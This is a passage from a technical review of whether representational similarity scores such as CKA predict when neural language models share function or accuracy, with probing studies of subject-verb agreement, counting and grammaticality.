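This is 2 when q = 1, but 4.25 when q = 2 and about 16 when q = 4. Noise in the weights thus penalises features that are larger or smaller than necessary. It also penalises hidden features that the output doesn't use, because errors in the readout weights let those features affect the output. The best solution under this kind of noise is the one with the minimum representation norm.

Two minimum-norm networks that compute the same function have the same similarities between hidden states, but two with the same similarities can still produce different outputs. For example, if a second network learned the same task with the labels "swims" and "swim" exchanged, then according to the formula of Braun and colleagues it would have exactly the same similarities as the first network and the opposite outputs.

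Their formula also allows the original example. In a solution with the minimum representation norm, the size of a hidden feature is the square root of its effect on the output, so the sizes would be 2 and 1 if the unrelated feature affected the output four times as strongly as grammatical number did. That is plausible for a language model, which has to predict all words, not only verb endings. Deleting number would then leave CKA at 0.97 even though the original network was as robust as possible.

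Real networks are nonlinear, and nobody has a full description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed it in ways that could not affect its output, for example by adding units with no outgoing connections or by duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. These changes altered the similarities between hidden states and, as in the linear case, made the network less robust to noise in its weights. Training that starts from small weights tends to find solutions close to the minimum-norm type, which may be why separately trained networks often have similar representations. Braun and colleagues describe this as a tendency, not a general rule, and say it needs evidence in each case.

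### When similarity does guarantee the same function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the points above, but the paper defines both terms more strictly than most studies that use CKA.

Two representations can be defined as similar if they contain the same information about the input. A practical version of this definition requires that a map from some permitted family, such as linear maps, convert each representation exactly into the other. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information useful for that task.

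The proof is short for linear maps. If a matrix M turns every vector z₁ of the first model into the second model's vector z₂, then any readout u of the second model has a counterpart in the first:

u · z₂ = u · (Mz₁) = (Mᵀu) · z₁

Anything that can be read from the second model can therefore be read equally well from the first. If there is also an exact map from the second model to the first, the two are interchangeable for every task that depends only on the input.

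Deleting the number feature in the worked example does not satisfy the definition. The original states account for all of the variance in the edited states, but the edited states account for only 80% of the variance in the original ones, because number makes up the other 20%. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two percentages as their score, so this pair scores 0.8. The guarantee holds only when the score is exactly 1. If the unrelated feature had size 10, the score after deleting number would be 0.99, and agreement accuracy would still be 50%.

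Reversing the number feature satisfies the definition because a second reversal undoes the first. The theorem therefore implies that some readout could choose the right verbs from the new states. It does not cover the original readout, which is now always wrong. Almudévar and Ortega state explicitly that models need to agree only if their readouts are ideal. Braun and colleagues compare the outputs that networks actually produce, so both results can be true.

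Almudévar and Ortega tested their predictions on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the chance that one layer could replace the other, through a small trained adapter, with little loss of accuracy. But layers were often interchangeable even when the score was low. CKA closely followed the reconstruction score (R² = 0.937) in the simpler networks where they tested it, so it's a reasonable proxy. However, the guarantee for the reconstruction score doesn't extend to CKA, and they tested no Transformers or language models.

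Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that networks with the same function should usually have similar representations, because harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. They prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no superfluous units, and a linear map plus a shift connects their final layers, then such maps connect their earlier layers too. Individual units also match. The theorem does not cover networks with the idle and duplicated units that Braun and colleagues describe, because those units are superfluous.

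This is a serious argument against treating the examples above as typical, since predicting text is hard. But it applies to pairs of networks that both solve the task, and a study of agreement accuracy needs models that differ in how well they solve it. In one common type of network, the matching units may also differ in scale. A difference in scale alone can lower CKA considerably, as in the fourfold enlargement, even when the units otherwise match perfectly.

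### What can be inferred in each direction

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains that if two models give clearly different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer of weights accounts for the whole difference. Some representational measure should then be able to detect the difference, though CKA could miss it if it lies in a low-variance feature such as grammatical number. Researchers can therefore test a measure by checking whether its score changes when the outputs are known to differ.

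Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment of this kind by Frances Ding and colleagues. Removing low-variance components from a model's representations significantly reduced probing accuracy, but CKA hardly changed. Researchers have since removed number information directly from language models and measured the effect on the models' choice of verb.

Two models with similar representations can still produce different outputs, because the similarity score may ignore a transformation that affects the readout. Models can also produce similar outputs from different hidden states, since different states can support the same function. Even when outputs are similar on a test set, they may not be similar on other inputs. Two models that both choose the right verb in "the farmer swims" may differ when the sentence contains an attractor, so comparing them only on easy sentences could make them look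 more alike than they are.

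## Similarity between models and what the models get right

Models with similar representations can differ in accuracy, but the theory doesn't establish how often they do. To find out, researchers need models that differ widely in accuracy and in little else. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) produced such a set in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, as a by-product of studying how much luck affects training.

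### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test items, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items.

The copies' accuracy varied far more on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On items that swap the subject and object this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. These items are fairly similar to subject-verb agreement, because both require identifying the subject.

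The copies all have the same size, design and pretraining, so none of these can be a common cause of similarity and accuracy. This makes the copies an easier test for similarity scores than a mixed collection of models.

### Distance from the most accurate model

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the 100 copies and several other sets of models to check whether similarity scores respond to differences in behaviour. For each set they did the following:

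1. Record the representations of many models or layers on the same sentences.
2. Take the most accurate one as the reference.
3. For each of the others, measure its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

A high correlation means that models further from the best one tend to do worse. The reference model has to be a good one, because two poor models may make different mistakes and be as far from each other as either is from a good model.

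They compared CKA and Procrustes distance with PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis. PWCCA pairs directions in the two models so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, then takes a weighted average of the correlations. The table shows their main results for text.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining run and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
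| Pretraining run and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run (the 100 copies) | HANS items where the word shortcut fails | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Items with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Items with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The correlations in the top two rows are high, but they are for probes. Probes take as input the same vectors that the similarity score compares, and the sets included layers and deletions that changed those vectors greatly. The other three rows use the models' own answers, which is the relevant comparison for subject-verb agreement.

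Ding and colleagues computed the distances between the 100 copies on ordinary sentences, and the distances gave some indication of accuracy on HANS. A rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.57 accounts for about a fifth to a third of the variation in ranks, so the distances would be a poor substitute for testing the copies on HANS. The result is still a success, because accuracy on ordinary sentences had barely distinguished the copies.

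The success did not extend to models with different pretraining runs, where the correlations for the items with numbers were not significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less on these items than on HANS, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to handle. The second explanation would cast doubt on comparisons of unrelated language models, which differ in much more than their random seeds.

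CKA came last of the three on HANS, probably because it gives so much weight to high-variance directions. In the last layer of BERT, Ding and colleagues had to delete 97% of the principal components, smallest first, before the CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between two pretraining runs. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance reached the equivalent threshold after about 85% of the components were deleted, when probe accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA reached it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. PWCCA has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model.

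Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the 100 copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the HANS items and joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. Joining a good copy to a poor one had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary items if the switch came early, but lowered it sharply if the switch came after about three quarters of the layers. Joining two good copies or two poor ones reduced accuracy only slightly at any depth.

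CKA also separated the groups only in the later layers. But the paper describes CKA as higher between the groups than within them, which is the opposite of what we'd expect from a similarity score and may be a mistake. The stitching result is clearer. Both comparisons use only the extremes of the range, so they don't show how well either method would place an average copy.

### The claim that models converge

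In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader argument that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Part of their evidence was that distances between inputs become more similar across vision and language models as the models get larger. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as expecting such alignment to go with better performance on other tasks. If that were generally true, similarity to other strong models would be a sign of accuracy.

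The link between representational similarity and performance depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the reported correlation holds only for the overlap of nearest neighbours. This measure takes, say, the ten inputs closest to a given input in each model and counts how many appear on both lists, ignoring how far away they are.

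Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. Large models' vectors have more dimensions, which worsens CKA's upward bias when there are few inputs. Large models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so there are more chances of a high score when the models are deeper.

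To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its vectors no longer matched the other model's, and recomputed the score many times. If the original score was the best of many layer pairs, so was each shuffled one. They then took a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and calculated

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. Suppose two small models have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones have 0.70 and 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the large pair goes from more similar to less similar.

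They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is only about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, so there was little to correct.

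Better language models therefore seem to match vision models more closely in which inputs they represent as similar. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But "better" here refers to general language performance, which can be a poor guide to accuracy on subject-verb agreement in hard sentences. A trend across a few model families is also weak evidence about which of two similar-sized models will make fewer errors.

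### More alike on the problems they fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares language models with each other and sorts the results by what the models got right. It tests 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems covering science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. The main results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

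Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that many solved. We would expect the opposite if models converged because they represent the world correctly. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584. Adding the two largest models gave nearly the same gap in CKA (0.901 against 0.839).

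One suggested explanation is that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which would make their vectors more alike. In the six models checked, attention was more diffuse on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it.

The pattern also varied by subject:

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
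| --- | --- |
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Commonsense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

In mathematics, the models' internal representations were more similar on problems the models could solve (CKA of 0.89) than on problems they couldn't (0.76). Usama and Chang think this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

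The simple average of the four gaps is only 0.02, much less than the overall gap of 0.067, so the overall gap may be partly due to the mix of subjects. If the hard and easy groups have different mixes, CKA will partly reflect how clearly the models separate one subject from another, which has little to do with whether they can solve the problems.

Raw CKA is also biased upward when there are few problems, and about 200 is few enough for this to matter. The hard and easy groups are similar in size, so the bias should raise both CKA scores about equally, and neighbour overlap is much less prone to it. But each subject has only 200 problems in total, so a subject with few hard problems could get a high CKA score on them just because there are few.

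The raw scores are even harder to interpret because untrained models can score higher than trained ones. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, measured on all 800 problems. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared Transformer design and that training makes models less similar. If so, a high score on hard problems could mean that the models' processing of those problems reflects little of their training.

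Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the difference exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They take this to mean that models process problems similarly but produce answers differently. However, the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Where the split falls also depends on a probe that may not be very reliable.

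Usama and Chang trained a related probe to predict one model's successes and then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). When they removed the information that such probes use, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers changed, depending on the set of problems. Because the probe's advantage was so small, there may not have been much shared information to remove.

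Usama and Chang's results show that a high CKA on a set of problems does not indicate that the models can solve them. But because they compared groups of problems rather than pairs of models, they did not directly test whether similar models have similar accuracy.

### Similarity and joint behaviour

Similarity has been a better predictor of how two models behave together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play eight games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. They measured similarity separately from the games, by running ordinary text through both models and averaging CKA over every pair of layers. The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92.

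Four of the games rewarded cooperation. The table shows the regression's estimate of how much the outcome would change if CKA rose from 0 to 1.

| Game | Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word guessing | Correct guesses of the partner's secret word from a one-word hint | +88.2% |
| Public good | Money after five rounds of paying into a shared pot | +34.8% |
| Divide a dollar | Money after five rounds in which both get nothing if they demand more than $1 in total | +29.9% |
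| Beauty contest | Closeness to two thirds of the average of both players' numbers | +4.5% |

The similarity scores of real pairs do not span the full range from 0 to 1. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses in the word game than the least similar pairs. The regression also accounted for each model's general level of success, so a few strong models that happened to be similar could not easily produce this result.

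In the other four games, both models brainstormed and then each wrote something short, such as a haiku. Pairs of more similar models produced less varied work. For haiku, the number of distinct responses out of ten fell by 3.4 for a one-unit increase in CKA (95% interval 2.0 to 4.8). Writing quality, as scored by another model, showed no clear trend with similarity in any of the four games.

The trends remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in general knowledge scores. In a further analysis, they controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor, but its effect on cooperation was small, with a coefficient of 0.060. The paper describes the scale in two ways, so this is either 0.06 standard deviations or 6% of the range between the least and most similar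 pairs. In the beauty contest, similarity was no longer significant once they controlled for how close the two models' numbers were.

The word game is the closest of the eight to an accuracy test, since every guess is right or wrong. But what counts as right depends on the partner, so two models with the same odd associations could do very well. In an agreement test, the correct verb is the same for every model. Writing quality does not depend on the partner in this way either, and similarity did not predict it.

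*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) also found that, in two Qwen3 models, languages in which the model gave more similar answers tended to have more similar representations. This result again concerns whether answers match, and matching answers can both be wrong. The link also does not always hold. Usama and Chang found higher CKA on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

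Training can also make models more similar without making them better. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small Transformers on artificial languages and started some of the models on only one part of the grammar. In one comparison of 30 training runs, this raised the average CKA between the attention layers of different runs from 0.249 to 0.303. Starting this way could also improve final predictions, but only in the smallest models. In larger models, it made the attention layers more alike across runs without improving predictions.

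### Layers, inputs and measures

The studies disagree about which layers matter, probably because they compared different sets of models. Brown and colleagues found the difference between good and poor copies of BERT in the later layers, while Potter and colleagues found that similarity in the first third of the layers best predicted both cooperation and variety. The 100 copies of BERT began with the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning seems to have left their early layers interchangeable. Models from different families can differ in how they represent words, starting in the first layers, and Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared understanding of word meaning helps pairs cooperate.

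For agreement, the later layers seem better to compare, or at least the layers where information about the subject's number reaches the position before the verb. Averaging over all layers would mix these layers with many others.

The inputs matter just as much. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, from BERT-style encoders to recent versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They measured similarity with RSA, the correlation between two models' pairwise distances. To see which sentence properties affect the score, they gave one model the original sentences and the other an altered version.

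Swapping the subject and object, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the score. Changing which noun did what in an embedded clause also had little effect. But changing negation, for example from "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Putting the words in random order lowered it from 0.47 to 0.22, so the models shared more than a list of the words present.

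The 100 copies of BERT ranged from 0% to 66.2% in accuracy on the subject-object distinction. Together with the subject-object result, this range suggests that two models could disagree completely about who visited whom and still get a high similarity score. This may be partly because Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, which could hide a difference at one or two words. The same problem would arise with grammatical number, because "farmer" and "farmers" share almost all of their meaning.

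Similarity scores also fell within sets of sentences that had the same syntactic form but different content. The average correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a varied sample. Much of the usual similarity evidently comes from broad differences between sentences, and minimal pairs remove most of those differences.

The measured similarity between models can depend on the measure, even when the models and sentences stay the same. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that neighbour overlap and global scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results are hard to interpret. Wu and Khosla avoided this problem by using one correlation throughout and changing only the weight given to nearby sentences. In web text, the correlation between the models' distances was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences but about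 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

This is consistent with the finding of Gröger and colleagues that neighbour overlap rises with capability. Overlap can rise from a low level, and two models can give a sentence the same neighbours at different distances. But the two sentences of a minimal pair are about as close as sentences get, and the models' distances match least for sentences that are close together. To predict accuracy on subject-verb agreement, a similarity score would have to compare sentences that differ only in the grammatical number of their nouns.

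## Information that can be read from a model but does not decide its answer

A probe for the subject's number targets the small difference that general similarity scores tend to miss. It also gives an answer for every sentence, so researchers can check whether it fails on the same sentences as the model. If the probe keeps succeeding where the model fails, the information is present but doesn't decide the model's answer. Researchers have found that probe and model fail together on agreement in an LSTM, but that their results differ in counting tasks.

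### Subject number in an LSTM

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, read the subject's number from an LSTM at each word of a sentence. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with five words between subject and verb, through the model and recorded several internal vectors at every word. These included the hidden state and the memory cell, a second vector in which an LSTM keeps information from earlier words. They trained a separate probe on each kind of vector to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural.

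They then tested the probes on two groups of sentences, depending on whether the LSTM had preferred the right verb or the wrong one.

| Vector | Probing accuracy, LSTM right | Probing accuracy, LSTM wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state, first layer | 74% | 57% |
| Memory cell, first layer | 76% | 58% |
| Hidden state, second layer | 90% | 62% |
| Memory cell, second layer | 91% | 65% |

Chance is 50%, and the figures are averages over the words of a sentence. These include the subject and the verb, where grammatical number is easiest to read whether or not the LSTM gets the verb right, so the gap between the groups was probably wider in the middle of the sentence.

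Giulianelli and colleagues looked for where the LSTM lost the subject's number by training a separate probe for each position in sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In sentences the LSTM got wrong, probing accuracy was already lower at the subject and the following word, before the attractor appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor. In sentences the LSTM got right, the attractor caused only a slight dip.

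The paper says the states after the attractor contain no information about number. But a probe that scores below chance predicts the wrong number more often than the right one, so the states may have carried the attractor's number instead.

The researchers also used the probes to correct the LSTM:

1. Run the model up to the subject and stop.
2. Apply the probes to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers.
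3. Shift each vector slightly in the direction that brings the probe's output closer to the correct number.
4. Let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual.

Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. Before the correction, the LSTM gave "suggest" a log probability 0.06 higher than "suggests" in the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". After the correction, the log probability of "suggests" was higher by 0.75.

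The test set has only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain is just three more correct answers. The gain on the 369 nonsense sentences is 18 more, which is better evidence. The method needs the right answer in advance, so it can test the probe but can't be used to build a better model. Moving the states in the direction the probe had learned changed the verb, so the test worked. But most of the errors remained, either because the shift was too small or because they had other causes.

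Agarwal and colleagues found much weaker alignment on individual sentences, but their probes recovered a syntax tree, which does not encode grammatical number. The LSTM probes recovered number, which determines the verb's form.

### Counts that a probe can read and the model gets wrong

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five language models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Three of them gave the same wrong answer every time. To train a probe, Venkatesh varied the list from 3 to 15 apples and fitted a linear regression to predict the count from the vector at the prompt's last token.

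| Model | Answer for ten apples | R² of the probe in late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | above 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 0.93 at the last layer |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 0.86 at the last layer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0.84 at the last layer |

For counts from 3 to 15, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of less than 0.4, so rounding the probe's estimate would usually give the right number. Of the five models, the two that counted correctly had the lowest probe scores in the table.

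However, the probe may have been reading the prompt's length rather than a count of apples. Each extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so a vector that encoded only length would have given the same R². Venkatesh fitted each probe on 13 prompts and reported no control for length. Testing prompts of equal length with different numbers of apples would separate the two explanations.

Venkatesh concludes that the error arises when an MLP, a block within a layer that processes each token's vector separately, overwrites the correct count. The evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to vectors from earlier layers. In the smallest Llama model, the top-ranked number changed from 12 to 8 at the MLP in layer 14.

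The details fit that account less well. The leading number before the block was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so the block replaced one fixed answer with another. Removing its output never produced the right count for ten apples. The larger Llama model supports the account better. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP with its average from a different counting task, the model was right for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples, but still wrong for 10, 12 and 15.

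Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a similar failure in counting letters. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

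Linear probes did much better, recovering the letter count at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. The researchers report that, unlike the subject's number in the LSTM, the count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly.

One study describes two stages at which information about a count is lost. In Qwen2.5 3B, probing accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information did not reach that token. The last two layers then shifted about 21 percentage points of probability away from the correct answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final MLP accounted for a shift of about 7.5 points. Larger versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did versions trained to follow instructions.

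The 80% and the 33% are not directly comparable, because the probes were also trained on words without the target letter and the number of possible counts differed between letters. For a rare letter, a probe may have had only two or three options. Still, the models' answers barely depended on the word, so differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A third study, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), trained a probe on the final layer's vectors, using only trials the model got wrong. The task had about 50 candidate answers, so chance was about 2%, but the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time. The final layer feeds the readout, so the information was still available at the last step.

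The same design would not work for agreement because there are only two possible answers. A probe trained only on errors could detect the model's answer and output the opposite, so it would be right every time even if the vectors contained no information about the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on sentences regardless of the LSTM's answer.

### Grammaticality probes and sentence probabilities

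Two studies from 2026 trained probes to classify whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, then compared the probes with the model's own probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the vector at the last token.

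The probe was not trained on minimal pairs, but it did better than sentence probability on BLiMP in all six models. It also did better on two collections of English sentences that researchers label individually. On subject-verb agreement, it scored 12 to 14 points higher in five models and the same in the sixth. On Dutch minimal pairs, sentence probability did better in all four models tested.

| Model | English agreement: probability | English agreement: probe | Dutch pairs: probability | Dutch pairs: probe |
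| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 94% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 97% | 82% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 79% | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88% | 88% | not tested | not tested |

The Dutch pairs are a harder test because the probe was trained only on English sentences. But the result also depended on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues calculated a second score, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence ranks above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The probe scored higher by that measure, at 0.59 to 0.73 compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for probability.

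Sentence probability depends on word choice and plausibility as well as grammar. The effects of word choice and plausibility mostly cancel out within a minimal pair, but not between unrelated sentences. A poor score on unrelated sentences therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't use grammar to predict words.

The English agreement result is more surprising, since minimal pairs should favour probability. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, which they say worked better than the plain sum. Michaelov and Arnett found that averaging over tokens can favour a verb form just because it splits into more tokens. The probe also had an advantage because it was given the whole sentence, including the verb.

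The probe and the probabilities measured different things. Their rank correlation on BLiMP was only 0.23 to 0.31. On pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", probability was better than the probe at identifying the more plausible sentence.

Li and Kim used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer vectors of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

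θ = μ_grammatical − μ_ungrammatical

A sentence with vector x then gets the score θ · x. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test was again BLiMP.

The probe's advantage over sentence probability on minimal pairs ranged from −13.4 to +6.89 percentage points. This advantage rose with model size and had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The probe did better on some sets of pairs in nearly every model, while sentence probability did better on others.

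Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was just detecting improbable sentences. They trained it on grammatical sentences with low probability and ungrammatical ones with high probability, so that anything it learned about probability would lower its accuracy. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They conclude that some grammatical information may never reach the output, and recommend treating probes and probabilities as complementary measures.

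That conclusion is plausible for the larger models, but neither study tested it directly. If a probe scores better than the model, a linear classifier can extract more information from the vectors than the model's probabilities reflect. The model may still use that information to predict other words, or use it for this choice but give it too little weight.

### The probe has its own labels and readout

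A small example shows how information can influence a model's answer without deciding it. Suppose the final vector before the verb is

h = (b, c)

where b is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and c records the number of the nearest noun in the same way. Suppose also that the difference between the output vectors of "swims" and "swim" is d = (0.4, 0.6). The model chooses "swims" if 0.4b + 0.6c is positive.

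| Subject | Nearest noun | d · h | Model's choice | Probe's answer for the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | Singular | 1.0 | swims | Singular |
| Singular | Plural | −0.2 | swim (wrong) | Singular |
| Plural | Singular | 0.2 | swims (wrong) | Plural |
| Plural | Plural | −1.0 | swim | Plural |

A probe trained to predict the subject's number learns to read b and ignore c, so it is always right, while the model is right half the time. The model does use the subject's number, which changes d · h by 0.8, but the nearest noun's number has a larger effect. Swapping the two weights in d would raise the model's accuracy to 100% without changing the probe's score.

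For a given pair of verbs, the model's readout is a linear classifier with weights d, so a linear probe on the same final vector could copy it by using the same weights. The best linear probe is therefore at least as accurate as the model, and it will usually be more accurate because researchers fit it to the correct labels. This gap can arise without any special mechanism that suppresses the right answer.

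A model may also encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another. In one version of the task, both subjects in every sentence pair were singular, so the subject's number couldn't help with the decision. A comparison version had the same number of training examples but no such restriction.

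Probes recovered the subject's number about equally well from both:

| Network | Subject number varied in training | Subject always singular in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| LSTM, average of states | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| LSTM, highest value of each unit | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| LSTM, last state | 81.5% | 78.9% |

Results for verb tense and the object's number were similar. Some of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. On the full task, starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy for subject number from 72–77% to 67–70%. This was still well above chance (50%), and restricting the training sentences again made little difference.

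The restriction to singular subjects was imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues used an automatic parser to find these subjects, and its labels matched those in the original probing data only about 88% of the time. Other nouns in the sentences could also be plural, so the networks were still exposed to the distinction between singular and plural.

In an artificial task without these complications, networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter, so it could not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information but did the task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep it.

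Such information is even more useful to a language model, because the model has to predict many kinds of words. After "The farmer that the parents love", the subject's number affects the verb and may also affect a later pronoun. A probe's success doesn't show which of these predictions use the information.

### What control tasks can rule out

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on a second task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags. A word such as "run" kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising words.

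They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means the probe does well on the real task but memorises poorly. The table gives results for ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
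| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got much of its score by memorising. The problem was worse for links in a dependency tree, where the control task attached each word at random to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones.

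Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

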